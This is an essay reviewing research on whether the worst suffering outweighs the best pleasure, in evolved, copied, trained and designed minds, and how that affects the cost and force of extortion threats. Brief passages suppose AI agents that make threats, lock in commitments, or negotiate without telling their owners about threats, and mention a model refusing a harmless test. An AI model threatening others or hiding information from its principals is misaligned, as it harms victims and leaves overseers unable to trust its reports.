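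In the simplest version, where each choice stands alone, an agent that always receives a reward of 10, or always −10, comes to expect it, so the part of its reward that depends on expectations shrinks to zero. This mechanism alone would make steady suffering fade as fully as steady pleasure, so evidence that suffering lasts longer would favour Christiano's explanation over one based only on expectations.

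Some of the evidence does point that way. *The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing* (Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues, 2019) used a long-running survey of Australian households to follow people before and after 18 kinds of event. It measured feelings with nine questions about mood and energy, and compared each person with themselves in other years. The emotional lift from every good event, including marriage and the birth of a child, disappeared within two years. People did not adapt in the same way to separation, serious illness or injury, or a large financial loss. Indiana Public Media (2021) describes the same study as finding that people generally recovered from the worst events after about four years, which would mean that they adapt to bad events too, but more slowly.

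Other studies partly support this. The psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues, quoted in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?*, found that people adapted completely to marriage but not to unemployment or severe disability, even after many years. However, *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* reports that people who had been through stressful events showed little change over a year on five measures, including life satisfaction and self-esteem, none of which measured pain.

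The effects of good fortune can also last. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, found that people who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, with no sign that the effect was wearing off. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Someone can remain more satisfied with their life without feeling much better from day to day, so the result is only a partial exception to Frijda's law.

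These comparisons are somewhat unfair to pleasure, because a serious illness may cause new pain every morning, while a wedding happens once. A fair test would compare a constant source of pain with an equally constant source of pleasure, but daily life has few constant sources of pleasure. That scarcity may result from the defences Christiano describes, but it makes his explanation difficult to test. Frijda's law, like Benatar's point about brief pleasures, is also mostly about how long feelings last, not how intense they get.

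### When false punishments are expensive

Another objection is that how much an animal loses from each kind of error depends on which options the environment offers. In the first example, an animal that wrongly disliked berries lost little because nuts were nearly as good. If nuts were worth 1 unit instead of 9, the animal would lose about 90% of its food by the same mistake, almost as large a loss as from licking the stone. False rewards are the greater danger when there are many ways to do well and a few disasters, but wrongly avoiding a large success can be nearly as bad when it is the only one and all the others are small.

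Biologists have studied real cases of both errors. An ecological trap is a place that attracts animals even though they do badly there, such as a meadow that looks ideal for nesting but is mown before the chicks can fly. *Beyond ecological traps* argues that researchers have neglected the opposite mistake, in which animals avoid good habitat, and that such avoidance could stop a population from reaching the size it needs.

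Wrongly avoiding something can also be harder to correct than wrongly seeking it. Meacham and Bergstrom (2015), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, imagine a fox that digs up burrows, gaining 1 unit if it finds a rabbit and losing 1 if it finds a badger. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in good country and three quarters in bad country, and the fox doesn't know which it is in. In their example, its best strategy is to give up once it has met two more badgers than rabbits.

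After 20 burrows, 11.1% of the foxes in good country wrongly believe they are probably in bad country. They have stopped digging, so they never discover their mistake, and they miss out on an average of half a unit at every burrow they pass. Only 0.2% of those in bad country make the opposite mistake, because foxes that are too bold keep meeting badgers.

The fox model resembles Christiano's argument in reverse, except that the foxes' feelings are accurate and only their beliefs are wrong. A badger bite hurts, so an overconfident fox soon learns its mistake. The animal with the stone can't learn this way because licking the stone feels good every time, so natural selection has to correct the feeling itself. The fox model is still a reason to doubt that unnecessary avoidance always does little harm.

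Simulations of evolution also suggest that the best bias varies with the environment. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) simulated populations of 1,000 agents that chose repeatedly between two options with different chances of a reward. In each of 200 generations, the least successful 5% left no descendants and the most successful 5% left two each. The agents could evolve to learn more from good surprises or from bad ones.

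In six of the seven environments where the chances of reward stayed stable, every run produced agents that learned more from good surprises. In the seventh and richest, where the options paid off 45% and 95% of the time, 64% of runs produced agents that learned more from bad surprises, which were rarer and so more informative. All the rewards in these simulations were genuine, so the results don't contradict Christiano's point about false ones. But they count against a general rule that natural selection favours pessimism.

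One reader tried to reverse the argument by treating false punishments as catastrophic and false rewards as harmless. The reversal fails because an agent that seeks the highest reward will find even rare false rewards and neglect everything else. Christiano's central point therefore still holds, although the difference between the two errors may be small where good options are scarce.

### Whether people can get past the defences

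Christiano concludes, optimistically, that if boredom and similar reactions are defences against false rewards, they make a very good world difficult but not impossible to create. These defences only had to be good enough to stop our ancestors from finding loopholes, and people who understand how their own minds work are much harder to stop. Our sense that nothing could be as good as torture is bad may reflect the pleasures people have been able to reach so far.

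He accepts that the defences might work against any possible method, in which case no outcome could be as good as the worst is bad, but he thinks this unlikely. Ecstatic seizures and the drug experiences that some people rank among the best of their lives are some evidence for his view, because they suggest that a brain can produce intense joy without any of the usual achievements. But these states are brief, and nobody has yet found a safe way to make them last.

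## Whether the asymmetry would hold in designed minds

Someone designing a mind from scratch could leave out boredom and any other effect natural selection had on pain and pleasure. Carl Shulman argued in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) that pleasure and pain would then probably take the same amount of energy to produce.

He had in mind computers that could run copies of animal nervous systems on far less energy than real animals use. Their owner could arrange the hardware to get as much pleasure as possible from each joule, or as much pain. Shulman called the best hardware for producing pleasure *hedonium* and the best hardware for producing pain *dolorium*. EA Forum's *Hedonium* uses the words on a grander scale, for arrangements of all the universe's resources. If hedonium yields H units of pleasure per joule and dolorium yields D units of pain, Shulman's default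 expectation, "by symmetry", is:

H = D

The production-cost ratio, k, is the disvalue a unit of resources can create divided by the value it can create. For someone who cares only about pleasure and pain, and weighs equal amounts of them equally, k is D/H. Shulman therefore expects k to be 1.

He accepts that evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. But he thinks this reflects what our ancestors stood to lose, and he sees no obstacle in principle to much more intense pleasures.

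Tomasik gives this some support on Reducing Suffering by comparing what pain and pleasure do in a mind. Most of the effects of one have a counterpart in the other. Pain makes an animal less likely to repeat an action and prompts thoughts about how to end the feeling, while pleasure makes repetition more likely and prompts thoughts about how to prolong it. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, whom Tomasik quotes, noted that both also narrow attention and push other goals aside. Stress hormones have no obvious opposite, but they probably aren't most of what makes agony bad.

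Even so, not knowing whether pain or pleasure takes fewer resources to produce is different from knowing that they take the same amount. Suppose you think it equally likely that pain takes a tenth of the resources that pleasure does and that it takes ten times as many. Your uncertainty is symmetrical, yet you are sure that H and D are far apart. The averages of k and 1/k are then both 5.05.

Shulman also thinks the symmetry seems to hold judging by agents' choices and the number of neurons involved. Knutsson (2017) asks how such data could support the symmetry. The choices observed so far are mostly those of humans and other animals. If evolution has skewed their feelings, their choices are a poor guide to hardware that never evolved.

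### What equal efficiency leaves out

Knutsson's main objection is that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compares the thesis to asking whether a joule could produce more "fearons", or units of fear, than "pridons", or units of pride. Doubts about units affect every comparison of pain with pleasure, but they are worse for designed minds because there is no person to ask. If the unit is the smallest noticeable difference, an engineer could build a machine that registers an enormous number of tiny steps in pain. Knutsson says we might feel that this was cheating, and that the machine wasn't suffering especially badly.

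The comparison with fear and pride is slightly unfair, since they aren't opposites. Ole Martin Moen argues in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. If he is right, it makes sense to ask how far a joule can move a mind in each direction. The answers could still differ, just as it takes more energy to carry a piano up the stairs than down.

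Knutsson also points out that H and D cover only the energy needed to run the hardware. Someone has to design and build it first, and this may be easier for pain. Suppose that designing dolorium takes 100 units of resources and designing hedonium takes 900, and that each unit used to run either one produces one unit of feeling. With 1,000 units of resources, a builder could produce 900 units of pain or 100 of pleasure, so k is 9. With a million, the totals are 999,900 and 999,100, and k is almost exactly 1. A difference in the resources needed for design therefore matters much less as the project grows, and hardly at all for a vast one.

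The two designs might also require most of the same work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* develops inputs that raise the "functional wellbeing" of language models, which it measures partly through the models' choices and reports. The same method can be inverted to lower it. *AI Wellbeing* doesn't claim that the models are conscious, but its results suggest that whoever learns to raise a designed mind's wellbeing may be able to learn how to lower it with little extra work.

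Knutsson's last objection matters most for peak asymmetry. Hedonium is the hardware that produces the largest *total* of pleasure per joule, and this may come from many mild pleasures instead of a few intense ones. Suppose that keeping any mind running costs 100 units of energy, and that a feeling of intensity x costs another x². The feeling produced per unit of energy is:

x / (100 + x²)

This is highest when x is 10, at 0.05. Suppose the best possible pleasure has an intensity of 20 and the worst possible pain 200. An efficient builder would run both hedonium and dolorium at 10, so H and D would be equal even though the worst pain was ten times as far from neutral as the best pleasure. So Shulman could be completely right about efficiency even if peak asymmetry were true of every possible mind.

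Which of these facts matters more depends on how a person weighs suffering. Someone who adds up suffering should care about D. Someone who thinks one mind in agony is worse than any number of minds with mild headaches should care about how intense the worst pain can get and what it takes to produce it.

Shulman suggested telling traditional utilitarians apart from those who give pain extra weight by asking what trades they would make between hedonium and dolorium. Knutsson replies that this mixes two disagreements. Someone might refuse to create a kilogram of each because they think pain counts for more morally, or because they think a kilogram of dolorium contains more pain than a kilogram of hedonium contains pleasure, and the refusal wouldn't show which.

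### Pleasure as relief

In a reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding questions why anyone should start by assuming symmetry. Shulman's expectation depends on pleasure being a positive counterpart to pain, which Vinding doubts. He suggests that cravings and needs may be what drives us both to avoid injury and to look for a partner. Satisfying a need makes it go away, which feels good by comparison, but once every need is gone there may be no better state to reach, as in the Epicurean view.

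In designed minds, even the best-engineered hedonium could do no more than remove all disturbance. H would therefore be zero, and k would be infinite however inefficient dolorium was.

Vinding cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who has experienced deep states of absorption and taken MDMA and a powerful psychedelic, and still maintains that pleasure does not exist as something positive. His testimony is interesting because people who doubt the value of bliss are usually told they haven't felt enough of it. But others describe their extreme experiences as immense joy, and it is hard to see why his description should override theirs.

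The theory also doesn't easily explain pleasures that don't follow a craving. Someone who walks past a bakery after a large lunch may enjoy the smell of bread without having needed anything. A defender can say that they must have had some slight dissatisfaction they hadn't noticed, but then it is hard to imagine what would count against the theory. Robinson and Berridge's rats without dopamine are also hard to explain, since they seemed to enjoy sugar without much desire for it. They may still have felt hungry, so the case isn't decisive.

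Vinding also argues that views about pleasure and suffering mostly range from symmetrical to strongly negative, so a person who is uncertain and gives some weight to each should end up on the negative side. *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*, an online essay about risks of extreme suffering on a vast scale, argues similarly that very few people think the best happiness is better than the worst suffering is bad. One reader objected that in a survey connected with the blog Slate Star Codex, about 10% of respondents preferred a gamble between heaven and hell, with a less than even chance of heaven, to certain oblivion.

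Those answers would imply that heaven is further above nothing than hell is below it. But 6% also said they would rather be certain of hell than not exist. Some may have been joking or careless. Others may have "existence bias", the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's term, quoted by Vinding, for a readiness to do almost anything to go on existing. In either case, the 10% is weak evidence about how good people think heaven would be.

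Even if pleasure and suffering have equal limits, Vinding thinks suffering could stay more intense in practice. If intense suffering helped animals compete, it might also help artificial minds compete, and someone who wanted a mind to be as motivated as possible might give it the strongest suffering available. This is a reasonable worry about what people will build, but it gives little evidence about what minds can feel. It also depends on stronger feelings motivating better, but a robot, like the hungry gazelle, would need only enough fear to make it run.

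### Complex goods and simple agony

The strongest reason to expect k to be above 1 comes from what people value, not from the energy needs of raw pleasure and pain. Many people don't think raw pleasure is the best thing there is. They want friendship, love, children, beauty and achievement, and they want these to be real. Most of them would not be impressed by a warehouse of machines that each felt the same bliss forever, but nearly everyone would be horrified if the machines were in agony.

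Christiano explains these demands as evolved defences against false rewards, but they affect the resources needed to create value wherever they came from. *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk* argues that if the best things are complicated and extreme pain is simple, the best things will probably take more computation, and so more energy, per unit of value.

For example, suppose one unit of resources can run a bare mind for an hour, either in agony worth −1 or in bliss. Someone who thinks bare bliss is worthless might find that the least resource-intensive life they value, with companions and a world to explore, uses 100 units an hour. If an hour of that life is worth +1, k is 100. If its richness makes it worth +20, k is 5. For k to fall to 1, the hour would have to be worth +100.

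One reader of the essay suspects that complex goods are worth that much more. They have found joy and satisfaction far more durable than simple pleasures or simple pains. Another reader replied that even if complex goods hold more value in the world today, someone trying to produce as much value as possible might still achieve less with the same resources than someone trying to produce simple pain.

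Demands for truth and variety make value harder to produce in different ways. Many would say that a man who is happy because he wrongly believes his wife loves him has something less valuable than a man whose wife does love him. Few would say that a man's despair over his child's death is any less bad if the child is in fact alive. So a producer of value may have to provide a wife who really loves him, while a producer of disvalue can use a convincing lie.

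The resources needed for design matter less as a project gets bigger, but a demand for variety matters more, unless making each joy different takes very few resources. Suppose someone thinks that the second copy of a joyful experience adds half as much value as the first, the third adds a third as much, and so on, but that every copy of an agony is as bad as the first. A thousand copies of the joy are then worth about 7.5 times as much as one, and a thousand copies of the agony are a thousand times as bad as one, so k is about 134. With a million copies of each, k is about 69,000.

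An obvious reply is that the evils of human life don't look any simpler than the goods. Friendship and love have opposites in enmity and hatred, and the misery of being betrayed by a brother depends on having a brother and a shared past with him.

That may be true, but it doesn't lower k, because someone who wants to create disvalue can ignore the complicated evils and pick the cheapest. Written out, the ratio is:

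k = (most disvalue any method yields per unit) / (most value any method yields per unit)

Adding complicated evils to the list of methods can raise the top of this fraction but can't lower it. To bring k back to 1, we would need a *good* thing as simple as agony and as good as agony is bad. Bliss is the only real candidate, and people disagree about it much more than about agony.

A better reply is that agony may be less simple than it looks. People who think bare bliss is worthless because no real person enjoys it might have to say something similar about bare pain. If suffering matters fully only in a mind with memories and a sense of itself, then producing it also requires a mind that takes substantial resources to run. In the example above, if such a mind takes 50 units an hour, 100 units can produce two hours of agony or one hour of a good life worth +1, and k is 2 instead of 100. But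 most people seem to think an animal's agony matters even if the animal has little sense of itself, so this reply probably narrows the gap without closing it.

The argument also has no force for someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter. For them, k depends on H and D alone. Two agents could therefore face the same machines and energy bill but have very different values of k, because one is much harder to please.

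### Copied, trained and designed minds

How much of our own asymmetry an artificial mind would share depends on how someone makes it.

The most direct method would be to copy a human brain in detail and run the copy on a computer. The copy would inherit whatever limits on pleasure and pain the original had. Running it would take roughly the same amount of computing in agony as in bliss, because the computer would simulate the same neurons either way. So if the worst suffering is three times as far from neutral as the best pleasure, the same computing could produce three times as much suffering as pleasure, and k is 3 for someone who cares only about total pleasure and pain.

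Copying would remove some differences in how long pleasure and pain last. An operator could run the best minute of someone's life, reset the copy and run the minute again, so that boredom never set in. Resetting would also stop a victim from passing out or dying. Raising the peak of pleasure would require changing the brain, and each change would make the copy a worse guide to what evolution produced.

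Another method is to train a system on human writing, as companies do with language models. These systems did not evolve, but they learn from people, who did. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) found a pattern of activity specific to descriptions of pain in each of 25 models. The pattern was about as distinct in models trained only to predict text as in those trained further as assistants, so it seems to come from human writing.

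In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models treat pain and pleasure alike. They told nine models to get as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. In one version, the prompt said that choosing 3 would also bring a moment of pain. In the other, it said that choosing 2 would also bring a moment of pleasure. A model therefore had to give up one point to avoid the pain or get the pleasure. When the prompt mentioned neither, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs.

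Seven of the nine models avoided pain more than they sought pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided even the mildest pain but almost never gave up a point for pleasure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up a point once the pain was strong enough, but put points ahead of pleasure. Only Command R+ consistently sought pleasure more than it avoided pain. Oddly, it avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating".

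This looks like a small version of the human asymmetry, but it could have more mundane explanations. Companies train their assistants to avoid harm, which may lead the models to avoid anything that mentions pain. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play for intense pleasure, and in one refusal mentioned addictive substances. Keeling and colleagues also suggest that the models may have learned a Western suspicion of pleasure from their training text. Tagliabue and colleagues note that tests of this kind often lack a matched control, such as a penalty that sounds equally bad but involves no feeling.

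A later study makes the asymmetry look even less like a fact about feelings. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, gave the same task to a single model, Gemma-2-9B-it. The model almost always avoided pain, but its response to pleasure depended on the wording:

| What the prompt offered | How it gave the intensity | Gave up a point by choosing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pain for choosing 3 | Number | 99.2% |
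| Pain for choosing 3 | Words | 98.5% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2 | Number | 97.8% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2 | Words | 0.25% |

The model treated pain and pleasure almost identically when their intensity was given in numbers, but it ignored pleasure in all but one of 400 runs when intensity was given in words such as "mild" and "intense". If the model had a stable range of feeling, this difference in wording should hardly matter.

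Bianco and Shiller then compared the model's internal activity on the two kinds of prompt. Adding the difference to the model's activity shifted its choice further towards 2, and subtracting it shifted the choice towards 3. At the most sensitive place they tested, the two effects were about the same size, though both required large changes. The model evidently uses information about pain and pleasure when it chooses, but Bianco and Shiller say this doesn't establish that it feels either.

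Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, explains that this gap is hard to close because internal states like these might be preferences, judgements about what is good and bad, or part of a role. An actor keeps track of how much pain a character is in without being hurt. If a trained model did feel something, its range could still be unlike ours, because it would have learned from descriptions of feelings and not from the nerves that produced them. Human writing could pass on a negativity bias, since English has more words for unpleasant emotions than for pleasant ones, but it wouldn't determine how intense a machine's best or worst feeling could be.

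Shulman's thesis best fits minds designed from scratch, which are also the minds we have the least evidence about. In a very simple agent, the neutral point may be only a choice about where to put zero. Tomasik thinks the neutral point is clearer in more human-like minds, because we can compare their states with familiar ones. If a reward affects a mind in the same way that eating chocolate affects ours, but more strongly, we can reasonably call it a greater pleasure.

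If a designed mind said that an experience was worth being tortured for, that alone would not show that the pleasure was as intense as torture, because anyone can write a program that prints those words. Tomasik would take such a report seriously only if it reflected what was happening in the rest of the mind, including how the experience affected its attention, learning and plans. He finds it plausible that a mind could meet this standard and still judge some pleasure to be as intense as torture.

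If so, a designer could choose how bad and how good a mind's experiences can get. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* discusses whether artificial minds could run on "gradients of bliss", moving between good and better states without suffering. Tomasik isn't sure this is possible, and doubts that the people or machines in charge would care enough to do it. They would be more likely to build whatever served their purposes. An agent that wanted to make threats could build a mind that can suffer very intensely, whether or not it can feel pleasure.

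## What the asymmetry implies for the cost and force of threats

If the worst suffering is far more intense than the best pleasure, an agent might be able to do enormous harm with few resources, and demand a lot in return for not doing it. Whether this follows depends on how extortion works, which is easier to see with money than with suffering.

Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing suffering on a vast scale, gives a simple case in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and every dollar matters equally to both of them. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but would also cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Baumann describes the situation with three ratios:

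Alice's gain if Bob pays / her loss if she presses = 1,000 / 500 = 2

Bob's loss if he pays / his further loss if she presses = 1,000 / 9,000 ≈ 0.11

leverage = Bob's loss if she presses / Alice's loss if she presses = 10,000 / 500 = 20

He expects extortion to work well only if Alice can gain more than she risks, Bob has more to lose by refusing than by paying, and the button hurts Bob more than Alice. If she demanded $9,000, refusing would cost Bob only $1,000 more than paying. If the button cost her $5,000, she would be risking five times what she could gain.

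In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann also gives Bob a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 and costs him $11,000, assuming he can go into debt. Her leverage falls from 20 to 4.4, which is still well above 1, but she now risks $2,500 to gain $1,000.

Whether this is a good bet depends on how likely Bob is to pay. Suppose Alice has found a way to commit herself to pressing the button if he refuses, but Bob thinks there is only a probability q that she will do it. Some people refuse all threats on principle, and Alice thinks there is a probability p that Bob isn't one of them. Call her demand D, the harm to Bob H and her own cost C. The threat is worth making if pD is greater than (1 − p)C, and Bob will consider paying if D is less than qH. Some demand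 meets both conditions when:

H / C > (1 − p) / (pq)

The left side is leverage. If q is 0.5, leverage of 20 makes a threat worthwhile when the chance that Bob isn't a refuser is above 9%. With leverage of 4.4, that chance has to be above 31%, and with leverage of 200, only above 1%. High leverage can therefore make it worthwhile to threaten people who will almost certainly refuse, and those threats are the most likely to end in harm.

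Under the formula, a threat can also be profitable with leverage of 1 or less. If Alice's button destroyed all her own money as well as Bob's, she could still profit on average from a demand of $3,000, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.5. Baumann thinks such a threat would lack credibility, though he sees no fundamental obstacle to it. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev goes further in his lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), and rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt its target more than the person who carries it out.

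### Executed threats and the value of the future

A threatener gets resources from the target if the threat works, and may inflict the threatened harm if it fails. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that executed threats could cancel the benefits of moral trade, in which groups with different values make exchanges that each considers an improvement.

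Moorhouse and MacAskill think that trade between groups who want different things is the most likely way to reach a future close to the best possible one. In one of their examples, most people want a very good version of ordinary human life, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the smaller group every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

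But differences in values also create opportunities for threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. People with the best values may also be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

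Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that executed threats could destroy most of the future's value even if they used only a small share of its resources. This could happen if suffering counts for more morally, or if some bad things take far fewer resources to create than any good things that would offset them (a production-cost ratio, k, above 1).

To see how much k matters, suppose that a share e of all resources goes to executed threats and the rest makes the best possible goods, with one unit of resources producing one unit of value. The net value of the future, as a share of the best possible, is:

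(1 − e) − k·e

This is negative when e is greater than 1/(1 + k).

| k | Share of resources at which net value reaches zero | Net value if 1% goes to executed threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.99% | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | −9.01 |

If k is 1, half of all resources would have to be used to carry out threats before the future became worse than nothing. This is hard to imagine, since threateners usually want resources for other purposes. If k is 100, using about 1% of resources this way would be enough.

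The calculation rests on the optimistic assumption that all other resources make the best possible goods. In a summary of the essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will achieve 5–10% of the value it could. That guess probably leaves out the risk of extreme suffering on a vast scale, which he sets aside as "a big caveat". If each remaining unit of resources produces only a tenth of the value it could, the future becomes worse than nothing when e exceeds 9.1% for a k of 1, and about 1% for a k of 10. Wasting 90% of the potential for good lowers the threshold as much as making k ten times higher.

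The formula also assumes that value keeps rising in proportion to resources, but some people think there is a limit to how good a future can be. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, the first unit spent on goods is enough to reach that limit, and 10 units go to executed threats with a k of 1. If extra goods can make up for harm, the other 90 units easily do so and the future is as good as possible. If goods and harms count separately, the goods are worth 1 and the harms −10. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future would be likely only if the first view is right and bad things don't weigh much more heavily than good ones. They conclude that preventing executed threats is worth a lot of effort, although they admit they have not looked deeply into the subject.

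Nobody knows how large e would be. If threateners control 10% of all resources, stake a tenth of that on threats and carry out one threat in five, e is 0.2%. With a k of 100, the future would lose about a fifth of its value, and a k of about 500 would cancel all of it. Some threats would probably end in harm. In *Extortion*, Konrad and Skaperdas (1998) modelled gangs that demand money from shops and found that gangs may destroy property even when everyone acts in their own interest. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill left negative futures out of their series to keep its argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely.

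### From intense suffering to cheap threats

So far, k has been an assumption. To argue from peak asymmetry to powerful threats, we have to show that more intense suffering means more disvalue per unit of resources, and that more disvalue per unit gives the threatener more leverage.

There are good reasons to take the inference seriously. A threatener can choose the worst thing within reach, even if agony is rare enough in nature for ordinary good moments to cancel it out, as Grace argued it may be. A threatener can also choose the target. Suppose nine groups have values that give a k of 1 and a tenth has values that give a k of 100. The average k is about 11, but the threatener can target the tenth group.

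Evolved beings can also already feel agony. Someone who threatens to create suffering in a designed mind has to persuade the target that the mind would feel anything. If the target thinks there is a 10% chance that it would feel something, the threatened harm counts for only a tenth as much. Few people have similar doubts about humans or other mammals.

Finally, dread can make a target give up more, and the threatener spends nothing extra to produce it. Dread adds less force to a threat if an AI agent negotiates on someone's behalf, because the agent may not feel dread and may not need to tell its owner about every threat.

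The inference is weaker at the next step, because a peak ratio is not a cost ratio. For someone who cares only about the intensity and duration of feelings, producing nothing but extremes gives:

k = peak ratio × (resources for an hour of the best pleasure / resources for an hour of the worst suffering)

If the worst suffering is ten times as far from neutral as the best pleasure but takes 20 times as many resources to sustain, k is 0.5. If the two are equally far from neutral but the best pleasure takes 100 times as many resources, k is 100. Designed minds may be symmetrical in both respects, though k could still be high for people who want more complicated goods than raw pleasure.

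k also gives a threatener leverage only if the target cares about the harm. If both sides can turn one unit of resources into one unit of what they value, leverage equals k, but only against a target that shares the values used to calculate k. A company that cares about nothing except profit would not pay to prevent suffering among strangers unless that suffering affected its sales. By contrast, someone who gives suffering five times the moral weight of equally intense pleasure faces five times as much leverage as someone who weighs them equally. Compassionate people are therefore easier to threaten, whether or not there is a peak asymmetry.

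What the threatener cares about matters too. Suppose Alice dislikes the harm she threatens a fraction a as much as Bob does. For each unit of resources she spends on it, she loses that unit and also suffers a loss of ak, so her leverage is:

k / (1 + ak)

If k is 100 and Alice minds the harm a tenth as much as Bob does, her leverage is 9.1. If k is 1,000, her leverage rises only to 9.9, and it stays below 10 for any k. Even a little shared concern therefore limits leverage, however easy the harm is to produce. Nearly all people dislike agony, which should make it a less effective threat among humans than harm to something only the target values. An AI agent without that concern would not face this limit.

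For a similar reason, Baumann suggests that bringing people's values closer together could discourage threats. He also sees a disadvantage in spreading your own values, because doing so gives extortionists more reason to target them.

Even with very high leverage, a threatener can't extract more than the target owns. Suppose a target has 1,000 units of resources and is certain that a threatener will spend 10 units on harm if the target refuses to pay. If k is 10, the harm is as bad as losing 100 units, so the target should pay up to 100 to avoid it. If k is 100, the harm is as bad as losing 1,000 units, and the target might give up everything. If k is 1,000, the harm is as bad as losing 10,000 units, but the target has only 1,000. When k is above 100, the same spending does more harm but can't extract more.

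A threatener who only wants resources could respond to a higher k by spending less. With a k of 1,000, one unit is enough to threaten 1,000 units of harm. The damage would then be no greater than before, and the table above, which keeps e fixed while k rises, would overstate how much a high k matters. But a threatener might still prepare more harm than the target could pay to avoid, because the target may doubt the threat. If the target thinks the threat has only a 10% chance of being carried out, it takes 10,000 units of threatened harm to justify paying 1,000. A threatener with a high k can therefore make up for low credibility by threatening more harm.

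The target must also have something the threatener can use. In one of Baumann's examples, Bob has a PhD instead of money, and Alice has a button that would annul the PhD and erase his memory of it. She can hurt him badly, but she can't extort him, because he has nothing she wants.

### Credibility, refusal and punishment

Carrying out a threat after the target has refused usually uses up resources and gains the threatener nothing. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) concludes that if a threatener can't commit in advance and would lose by carrying out the threat, the victim should expect nothing to happen and pay nothing. This is true at any level of leverage. In Baumann's example, if pressing the button cost Alice $1, her leverage would be 10,000, but she would still have no reason to press it once Bob had refused.

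Shavell and Spier found a different result when the threatener would benefit from doing the harm. A cruel threatener can therefore be credible without any commitment. If the threat can be repeated, the victim may go on paying indefinitely, and the hope of further payments keeps the threatener from doing the harm.

Threateners who would lose by doing the harm need another way to be believed. Daniel Ellsberg's 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* lists four. Threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, put up something they will forfeit if they back down, leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or seem irrational. A high k makes some of these easier. To be believed, a threatener must have more than $500 of money or reputation at stake if carrying out the threat costs $500, but the prospect of slightly wounded pride may be enough if it costs $5.

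Advanced AI systems might be much better at making commitments, for example by letting others inspect their code. It isn't clear whether this would help threateners or their targets. A threatener has nothing to gain from threatening a target that has visibly committed to refusing, but the target may do better by giving in if the threatener has visibly committed to doing the harm. Baumann finds no obvious solution even for two agents that can predict each other perfectly, and the outcome may depend largely on who commits first.

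Two agents may also commit at the same time. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Both commitments are credible, but they can't both succeed. A better ability to commit could therefore lead to more threats being carried out.

A target can try to discourage threats by refusing all of them. The United States, for instance, has a public policy of not paying ransom to terrorists. If paying encourages others to make threats, it may cost the target much more than the sum demanded, so refusal is most useful to someone who faces many possible threateners. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* argues, however, that threats are effective and hard to resist when they come from one powerful extortionist with many potential victims. Following through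 against one victim can persuade the rest to pay.

Refusal can also increase harm if it doesn't deter enough threats. Suppose that targets who sometimes give in face 100 threats, of which threateners carry out 10. If the targets adopt a policy of refusal and threateners carry out every remaining threat, the harm halves if 5 threats remain but doubles if 20 do. With high leverage, threats can be worthwhile for threateners even when few targets give in, so a policy of refusal has to be very widespread to work.

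Retaliation has a similar drawback. Bob's button made Alice's threat much less attractive, but if both press, they lose a total of $13,500 instead of $10,500. A group can also split the work of retaliating by promising to punish anyone who threatens a member, but Baumann notes that each member then has an incentive to leave the work to the others.

The law can deter threats before anyone has to decide whether to refuse. Suppose Alice faces a 20% chance of a $10,000 fine just for making her threat. The expected fine is $2,000, so if she demands $1,000, she would lose money on average even if Bob were certain to give in. But if her leverage is high, she may be able to demand $5,000, which exceeds the expected fine. To deter her, the expected fine must exceed what Bob would pay, but it doesn't have to match the threatened harm, which could be far larger.

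Shavell (1993), in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, adds that punishing blackmail lets people act without worrying that they may have to pay to keep a lawful but embarrassing secret. Most people would gain from such laws, but in Konrad and Skaperdas's model, gangs sometimes respond to better police protection by increasing their activity. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that groups with very different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. Fines would do little to deter an agent powerful enough to ignore the law.

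### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to accept that some threats will happen and try to make them harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a blog post the following year.

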